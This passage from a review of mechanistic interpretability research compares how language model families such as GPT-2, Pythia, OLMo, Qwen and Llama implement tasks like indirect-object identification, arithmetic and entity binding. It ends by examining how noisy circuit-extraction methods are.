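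If the model relies on repetition, as in this account, it should make more errors when both names occur twice, for example when an extra sentence about Mary comes between the two mentions of John. On such prompts GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary had no such effect.

But the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these sets left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the full model's, a gap nearly as large as the full model's normal logit difference of 3.56. Any comparison that uses this circuit as its reference has the same limitation.

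### GPT-2 medium and a second task

Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and thought its circuit might be more complex, because some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to the names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, analyzed the circuit in full and found every type of head from the smaller model, connected in the same way.

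The main difference is in the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. These heads hinder GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium has one important head of this type, and it helps the model get the right answer because it attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 medium a task that seems unrelated. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads important for either task, 25 were important for both. Duplicate-token and induction heads find the earlier mention of the object, and mover heads copy a colour. The circuits differ in the middle, where the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads to direct the mover heads towards the word to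 copy, while indirect-object identification uses S-inhibition heads to direct them away from the wrong name.

GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of these questions right, although it always answered with one of the three colours. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in indirect-object identification, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the original circuit. So part of what GPT-2 small and medium share is probably a general mechanism for choosing among candidates in the text, not one specific to sentences about giving.

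### Pythia models across sizes and during training

The two GPT-2 models come from the same developer and training recipe. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied a different family, Pythia, extracting circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over the course of training on 300 billion tokens. Because there were many checkpoints, they used a fast approximation to patching that scores every connection using gradients. They then kept the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

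Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of all these sizes, as the models learned the task or just before. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million one. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit on how quickly the heads can form, regardless of model size.

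Individual heads kept changing after the model had learned the task. In Pythia-160M, some heads that did a job early in training later did it weakly or stopped, though performance didn't fall. Larger models also used more components. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless report that the overall algorithm stayed the same during training and was similar across model sizes. They looked for types of head that earlier research had described, and confirmed with path patching that these belong to Pythia's circuits. This method provides good evidence that the known parts recur, but it is less suited to detecting parts that nobody had described before.

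They also found that Pythia's copy-suppression heads, the counterpart of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, differ by lowering the logit of the wrong name, which helps with the task. By the time these heads act, both names are already likely predictions, and the heads push down the one that has occurred more often. GPT-2 medium's negative head does much the same, so the difference is between GPT-2 small and the other models rather than between the two families.

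### Similarity scores within and between families

Sun and Toneva applied Congruity, their method for comparing networks without naming an algorithm, to the same two families. They used the circuits that Merullo, Tigges and their colleagues had found, with ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

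Sun and Toneva interpret these scores as confirming that each family has its own algorithm, and conclude that one could study Pythia-160M to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task. They interpret the earlier papers as showing that Pythia's circuit is consistent across sizes but different from GPT-2's. Tigges and colleagues emphasize the similarity, because they found the same types of head in Pythia as in GPT-2. The two groups may be describing the circuits at different levels of detail. A method that compares representations could detect differences that a description such as "find the repeated name, suppress it, copy the other" leaves out.

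Model family could also explain the scores. Models in one family share a tokenizer, training data and many design choices, any of which could make it easier to map one model's representations onto another's, whatever algorithm they run. Sun and Toneva's hand-built transformers show that the method can separate algorithms, but they don't rule out that it also separates families. A useful control would be a task that two families are known to solve in the same way. Sun and Toneva also can't explain why Pythia-160M scored higher than expected against GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M against GPT-2 small, though they suggest that the name movers in these pairs may have similar representations.

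### Different heads matter most in three larger models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the strongest claim of divergence. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of the 64 expert subnetworks in a layer, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. All three models gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of 500 prompts.

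Xu selected four groups of heads in each model based on where they attend, and replaced each group's output with its average. Xu then measured top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's most likely next token was the right name. For the name-mover and S-inhibition groups, Xu also compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, averaged over ten draws. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets.

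| Model | Accuracy before removal | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

Previous-token heads matter most in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that researchers have to work out the circuit separately for each model.

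The controls support some of these results better than others. The effects of removing random heads had standard deviations of 4 to 14 points across draws. The effects of S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo and of name movers in OLMoE are well outside that range, but the effect of name movers in OLMo is not. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads, the ratio of their effect to that of random heads was infinite with a single random draw, because removing the random heads happened to improve performance. The ratio fell to 4.8 with ten draws.

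The largest effect, the drop of 82 points in Pythia, has no ten-draw control. Removing the same heads left Pythia's accuracy on another task (completing a range of years) unchanged, so the removal didn't simply break the model. But top-1 accuracy doesn't show whether Pythia then chose the wrong name or a word that isn't a name. It's also unclear how these heads contribute. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads matter because the induction heads use their output, yet removing Pythia's induction heads lowered accuracy by only one point. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, finds that the selection threshold catches only three of the six heads in Pythia 1B's full induction circuit, which could partly explain the small drop. But those three account for 94% of the circuit's effect on copying, so the missing heads are unlikely to fully explain it.

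The preprint also says that GPT-2 small can't do the task. Its "GPT-2 124M" had a top-1 accuracy of 13% and preferred the right name on 57% of prompts, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for it. Xu probably tested a different model. The companion paper lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a nanoGPT model, an independent reimplementation trained on the web dataset FineWeb-10B. This explanation is an inference, because the preprint on indirect-object identification doesn't say which weights it used. If it's right, Xu's figures don't cast doubt on the original circuit, but the conflict does undermine Xu's suggestion that models become able to do the task only at around a billion parameters.

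### Three readings of the differences

One can describe differences between these models in three ways, and each makes a different prediction about experiments.

**The same algorithm with different heads.** If models differ only in which heads perform each function, researchers should find the same types of head, connected in the same way, in different places. This fits most of what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium and what Tigges and colleagues found during Pythia's training. Such differences are to be expected even between training runs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, six small models that differed only in their seed learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, each using a different set of heads. One relied on the first layer alone, while others relied partly or mainly on the last few layers.

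Models may have all the same parts but depend on them to different degrees, or have backups for different parts. Much of Xu's evidence fits this reading. Removing a group of heads measures how much worse a model performs without it, and GPT-2 small still performs very well without its name movers. By that measure, the name movers would not count as important in GPT-2 small either, even though they produce the answer.

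Pythia 1B shows similar redundancy. Removing its name movers slightly improved accuracy, while removing its S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33 points and removing both groups lowered it by 53. With both removed, the average logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, meaning that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. So the name movers contribute, as Tigges and colleagues had found in the Pythia family, but other heads can compensate when they are removed.

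The choice of measure also exaggerates the contrast. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed top-1 accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models. OLMoE's top-1 accuracy starts low mostly because some other word outranks both names on about 41% of prompts. Removing previous-token heads may have raised accuracy by 26 points by making those other words less likely, without changing how the model picks between the names.

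The models use different algorithms only if their parts do different things or their steps use different information. Xu's experiments leave this open, because they select heads by where they attend and don't trace what they do. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. Xu describes the heads in OLMo as reducing the wrong name's logit, which is closer to what the negative head in GPT-2 medium does. Both kinds of head attend to the repeated name, so selecting heads by attention can't tell them apart. Xu also averaged over sentences with the names in either order, although the circuit within a single model can depend on that order.

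A model might do the task largely without attention heads of these types. In a forum comment, Aryaman Arora discusses a remark that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size as GPT-2 small, does it through a composition of MLPs, and suggests that GPT-Neo may be unusual because it was trained without dropout. The comment cites no published analysis to support this, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because Wang, Merullo and Xu all searched only among attention heads.

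The test that separated position from name in GPT-2 small could help decide between the second and third readings. An experimenter would alter the recorded position of the first "John" in OLMo or Pythia 1B while keeping the name the same, then do the reverse. If a model responded mainly to the name, it would be running a different algorithm from GPT-2 small at that level of detail, even if it had every type of head in the original circuit.

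## Other mechanisms compared across language model families

Researchers have studied indirect-object identification more than any other task, so its mixture of shared parts and shifting roles may not occur in other tasks. They have also compared model families on arithmetic, ordered sequences, matching people to facts, grammar and computer code. Most of these comparisons cover only a few models, and some show where a signal appears but not how the model computes it.

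### Comparing two numbers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% of 1,000 questions correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to turn a "yes" question into a "no" question, then used activation patching to measure how much of the logit difference each attention head's output at the last position restored.

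| Model | Layers | Layer of strongest head | Share restored by strongest head | Next two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20, 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely on one or two attention heads, while Llama and Gemma rely on many. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out more clearly than the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

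Their evidence about timing distinguishes the families more clearly. They plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" questions were mixed together before the layer with the strongest head, which was 61% to 67% of the way through the network, and separate after it. In Llama they were already separate by layer 13, and in Gemma they were partly separate by layer 18, both a little over 40% of the way through. The strongest heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to pass on an answer that already exists. But these plots show only the largest differences between activations, so the Qwen models may also hold the answer earlier in a less prominent form.

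Llama encodes up to three digits per token and so has fewer tokens to compare, which could explain its early signal. Tokenization can't explain the early signal in Gemma, which splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen does.

The Qwen models may also be less alike than the researchers suggest. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both of the strong heads in layer 24. One of those strong heads is the main input to a neuron that promotes "yes", and the other is the main input to a neuron that promotes "no". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar arrangement, and connections into its strong heads restore up to 25% of the difference. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest connection restores only 2%. All four Qwen models have prominent heads at a similar depth, but the evidence that their components are connected in the same way comes mainly from two of them.

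All six models were sensitive to the leading digit of each number. This is weak evidence of a common algorithm, because most comparisons between random four-digit numbers can be decided by the leading digit alone, and any successful method has to use it.

Xu studied a related task in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. A sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 42, and all three models did this 99.6% of the time. Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the last position to the starting year. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

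The contrast is smaller than the accuracy figures suggest. In OLMo, removing the five heads cut the average logit lead of valid years over invalid ones from 5.0 to about 3.0, so these heads contribute even though the model can answer without them. Xu also ranks previous-token heads above the year-reading heads in OLMoE, because removing them lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the year-reading heads. However, there were eight previous-token heads and only five year-reading heads, and removing the eight reduced the logit lead slightly less than removing the five.

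### Adding two numbers

Two papers on addition studied nearly the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds a version of the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) finds a "bag of heuristics" in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models.

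Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a model's representation of the number *a* as a generalized helix, made of one straight line and several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\Big]^{\top},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

The matrix *C* places these components in the residual stream. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. On the circle with period 100, nearby numbers are close together, so the position shows the number's approximate size.

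To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers fitted a helix to the activations and patched in the fitted vector instead of the real one. In GPT-J, the real vector raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, the helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

They then traced addition through GPT-J:

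1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 read the answer from that helix and raise its logit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call GPT-J's method Clock because it adds two numbers by rotating around the circles, but they couldn't isolate the computation in the second step. In the small modular addition networks, Clock used attention to multiply the two inputs, while Pizza added them and did the rest of the computation in the MLP. GPT-J's attention heads mostly deliver the inputs and its MLPs combine them. This split resembles Pizza's, so the name "Clock" fits GPT-J's method only when the method is described coarsely.

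Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in Llama 3 8B. One neuron is active on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers assigned 91% of these neurons to a type of heuristic, such as responding to an answer or an operand in a certain range. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if about 60% of the relevant prompts matched. They argue that the model produces the answer through an unordered combination of these heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

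The two accounts overlap, because the same neurons can fit both descriptions. When a model adds 37 and 48, for example, some neurons might promote answers in the eighties and others might promote answers ending in 5, so that only 85 gets support from both groups. Nikankin and colleagues would say these neurons apply two heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say they read the sum's position on the circles with periods 100 and 10. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar split in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path computes its last digit exactly.

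GPT-J's mistakes fit either description. More than 70% of its wrong answers are off by exactly 10, so they have the right last digit but the wrong size.

The accounts conflict over whether the model first forms a representation of the sum that later neurons all use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that late neurons in GPT-J mostly vary periodically with *a* + *b*, while earlier ones vary periodically with *a* and *b* separately, which supports a shared sum. A more direct test could change the last digit of the represented sum by moving the representation around the period-10 circle just before layer 19. If late neurons use a shared sum, the ones tuned to the last digit should all switch to the new digit. If each neuron computes its own pattern from the two inputs, many should continue to promote the old digit.

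Some newer evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition procedure for different tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the model answers questions about hours, days and months by adding in base 10 and then converting the result. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then map 14 to February. Small transformers trained on modular addition instead compute the modular sum in one step. The paper isolates 28 neurons that write to circles of particular periods, so the mechanism can be described as a set of specialized neurons at one level and as a reusable procedure at another. The paper makes no claim about other models.

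It is less certain whether the three families add in the same way. Both teams report broadly similar results across their models, but the helix representing the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have gates that multiply one set of activations by another. Nikankin and colleagues had also found neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

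Both studies also used only numbers that fit in a single token. A model such as Gemma 2 9B, which reads one digit at a time, needs extra steps to assemble each number. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier studies of models with about 7 billion parameters that found attention heads that route carries, and separate stages for adding columns and passing on carries. Some differences between families may therefore come from how they tokenize numbers.

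### Successor heads and retrieval heads

Some comparisons look for one kind of attention head instead of a whole circuit. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as Monday into Tuesday. These heads appear in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models. The paper defines successor heads by the effect of their copying matrix, not by where they attend.

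Xu tested the same ability with 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The three models predicted the next item correctly 76% to 81% of the time. Successor heads have to read the current item, so Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended to it most selectively. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Five selected heads | Random heads in the same layers | Previous-token heads |
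|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21 ± 30 | −28 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −58 ± 18 | not the main effect |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21 ± 32 | −58 |

These results are weak evidence about whether successor heads recur. All five of OLMo's selected heads are in its first layer, where removing almost any heads disrupts the processing of the input. Pythia's top candidate places 91% of its attention on the previous item and only 7% on the current one. Xu also didn't check whether the selected heads turn items into their successors, so the selection could have missed the heads that Gould and colleagues described. From these figures, OLMoE does seem to depend heavily on previous-token heads for this task.

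Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy relevant information from anywhere in a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a small set of them in every long-context model they examined, across several families. Models seem more likely to share this type of head than to have it in the same location, since the six small models that Xu trained to retrieve a code word each used different heads.

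### Matching names to attributes

To complete "Ann lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Ann lives in", a model must track which city belongs to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a matching vector, called a binding ID, to the representations of a name and its attribute. Swapping Ann's and Tom's binding IDs should then make the model answer with the other person's city. They found this behaviour in sufficiently large models from both the Pythia and LLaMA families.

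*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that language models bind names to cities partly by position. To retrieve Ann's city, a model finds her place in the list and looks up the city with the same place. This becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle of a long list, so models then also use a lexical mechanism, which finds the city through the name paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the city. The paper separated these mechanisms using interchange interventions in which each one predicted a different answer, and found a similar mixture across several model families.

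This is stronger agreement than a shared type of head, because the experiments tested what information the models use. A simple prompt can hide a difference between models. With only two pairs, the list has no middle, so a model that relies on position can answer as well as one that uses all three mechanisms.

On Xu's prompts, which had two pairs, the right city was the most likely next word 49% of the time for Pythia 1B, 79% for OLMo and 91% for OLMoE. Pythia did better than chance, though Xu describes its score as essentially chance. Its prediction could have been any word, not only one of the two cities, and it ranked the right city above the wrong one on 73% of prompts.

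Removing the five heads that Xu had selected for attending to the right city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, and all five gave the wrong city nearly as much attention as the right one. Pythia could apparently do much of the task, but these heads interfered. When Xu excluded heads that attend mainly to the first token, removing the next five candidates lowered Pythia's accuracy by 16 points. With the same exclusion in OLMo, removing the selected heads had no real effect.

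Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy the most in both models, by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, since these heads mattered most in OLMoE on three of four tasks. The evidence is thin because OLMoE was the only such model tested, its result for year ranges was close, and OLMo shows the same pattern on this task though it is not a mixture of experts.

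### The same grammar in different languages

Comparing models trained on different languages is a demanding test because the models share neither training text nor vocabulary. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same size and architecture, on English and Chinese versions of indirect-object identification. GPT-2 preferred the right name on 99.5% of prompts and CPM on 84.5%.

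Path patching found largely the same circuit in GPT-2, an English model, and CPM, a Chinese model. Both have duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, connected in a similar way. The clearest difference is that GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has a copy-suppression head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and makes the model less likely to predict the repeated name. Pythia models also have a head of this kind, so the same variation appears between English models and between languages.

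This is some of the best evidence that the circuit isn't specific to one dataset. The two models have the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant. As in the Pythia study, the researchers looked for types of head already known from GPT-2, so they could have missed others.

Within a single multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, how often each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese tasks, compared with 0.48 between the English task and an unrelated one about verb tense. The 0.48 correlation is a useful baseline because it suggests that some heads are active on almost any text.

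The verb-tense task requires different steps in English and Chinese. To complete "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English requires "walked", but Chinese repeats the same verb form. In Qwen2-0.5B, heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. Two other heads promoted past-tense words and were much more active in English. Removing the last few MLP layers reduced the share of prompts with the right top answer from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. The low starting point in Chinese limits this comparison, but the model appears to use the same copying step in both languages and add a step in English for the ending.

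*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports a similar overlap in how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, an attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. This signal lies along the same direction in both languages, and changing it can switch the verb from singular to plural in either one. Like the BLOOM result, this overlap is between two languages in one network, where the heads have the same weights for both. It is therefore weaker evidence of universality than the match between GPT-2 and CPM.

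### Concepts in code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. It concludes that the same constructs have dedicated circuitry in both models, but that the circuitry is in different places and builds up differently over the layers.

The method works on one construct at a time:

1. Write 50 varied prompts that use the construct, and 50 in which its keyword appears elsewhere, such as in a comment.
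2. Record the MLP output at the last token in every layer, and count each number in it as active if its size exceeds 0.5.
3. Keep the numbers that are active across all the prompts that use the construct.
4. Calculate what fraction of these are not active across the prompts with only the keyword.

The constructs ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break", the number of active components jumped in layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but stayed near zero until layers 10 to 12 in DeepSeek. DeepSeek shared about twice as much between equivalent Python and Rust constructs as Qwen did.

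A cutoff of 0.5 may not be equally strict in both models, because typical activation sizes can differ between models and layers. Every component above the cutoff was active on every variation of a prompt. Wilam takes this as a sign of stable concept detectors, but some components may have large activations whatever the input. The agreement between rankings could also come partly from the prompts, because both models received the same keywords and Wilam finds that a construct scores higher when its keyword is less ambiguous.

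The causal evidence covers only Python in Qwen. Removing the selected components had a clear specific effect for four of the seven constructs in the main results, a marginal one for two, and none for "break". At most, removal lowered the probability of the right token by only about 5% more on prompts with the construct than on the others.

The study measures which constructs a model distinguishes, not the steps it uses to process them. Two models could distinguish the same constructs and process them with different algorithms, or use the same algorithm at different depths. The results therefore suggest that models agree on which constructs they distinguish and differ in where they do so, but do not show whether they use the same algorithm.

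### Levels of agreement and difference

The table separates agreement on an algorithm's steps from agreement on which component types models have or which distinctions they represent. It omits comparisons of two languages within one model.

| Task | Models | Level at which they agree | Level at which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers (Bhardia and colleagues) | Four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Function, including sensitivity to the leading digit | Circuit: depth at which the answer appears, and prominence of single heads |
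| Completing year ranges (Xu) | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE 1B-7B | Function; heads that read the starting year contribute | Circuit: how much accuracy depends on those heads |
| Addition (Kantamneni and Tegmark; Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 and 3.1 | Representation of numbers, and a coarse algorithm that combines size with last digit | Probably finer steps, especially in Llama |
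| Continuing sequences (Gould and colleagues; Xu) | GPT-2 small, several Pythia models, OLMo 1B, OLMoE 1B-7B and others | Type of head, in the models Gould and colleagues tested | Circuit: which heads matter most, though the controls are weak |
| Retrieval from long texts (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | Several long-context families | Type of head | Circuit: location of the heads |
| Matching names to attributes (Gur-Arieh and colleagues; Xu) | Several families; Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE 1B-7B | Algorithm: mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval | Circuit: which groups of heads help or interfere |
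| Indirect objects in English and Chinese (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, CPM-distilled | Algorithm, and most types of head | Circuit: how the model suppresses names |
| Python and Rust constructs (Wilam) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B | Which constructs the models distinguish most | Depth and build-up over layers; algorithm untested |

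## How much circuit-finding methods contribute to the differences found

Researchers usually compare models by finding a circuit in each and looking for differences. This works only if the method returns the same circuit when nothing relevant has changed. Several recent studies checked this by finding circuits repeatedly in a single model, and the circuits often differed.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

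In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, after which the model should predict the target. This is the kind of literal copying that induction heads do. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that drew on all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using new words each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

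Their extraction method, ACDC, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces a connection's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. These circuits were good by the usual standards. Each did better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to almost zero.

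To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, this overlap averaged 0.37 for circuits from different bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so the low overlap between bands is not by itself good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Across the five models, the gap between these two figures was 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically reliable but small compared with how much repeated extractions differed.

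Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found in only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added one band's own connections, and measured accuracy on every condition. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73 on the others. The gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on the original band, compared with 81% in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

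Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five recovered only 14%. Redundancy can explain this difference. If either of two connections is enough for a step, ACDC can drop one but then has to keep the other. Small differences between prompts can decide which one it keeps, so two extractions may keep different connections for the same step.

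A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. Circuits differed between bands, but a band's own connections helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as they helped that band.

### Whether the tests could have found a real difference

These results would mean little if the tests could never detect two algorithms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy the token that had followed the query earlier in the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs.

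In those six networks, the overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore distinguish these two rules, but they rely on different kinds of component. It might not distinguish two ways of doing the same copying, such as standard induction and pointer arithmetic.

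The evidence that the copying circuits are interchangeable also has limits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. Their explanation is plausible because the pattern mostly reversed in the agreement task, where rare words didn't consistently have larger circuits.

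They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band. But these scores came from swaps in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The stream probably already contains the answer there, so two different ways of finding it could both pass this test.

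There is good evidence that extraction is noisy and that many different sets of connections are each enough to perform the task. The evidence is weaker on whether the model normally runs several complete pathways in parallel, which Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report two largely separate circuits for indirect-object identification in GPT-2. They found the second by repeating their search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, even with all other connections set to zero.

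However, when the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy was 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is disabled. In both cases, the two circuits are not independent pathways that the intact model could use interchangeably.

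### What the experimenter leaves running

A circuit's score also depends on which connections stay active during the test. The strict approach keeps only the connections the method selected. A common alternative keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five of their conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these connections scored about 12% on the strict test and about 97% on the lenient one, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A lenient test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. It can also hide differences between two circuits, because it restores connections that one or both of them left out.

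### Circuits that serve every task

Two models may also appear to share a circuit for a task because the method finds components that the models need for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, indirect-object identification and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each example, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores on a gradient-based approximation to patching. They built each task's circuit from the components kept for at least half of its examples.

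When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across examples. Typically, 89% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. When the components were individual MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit.

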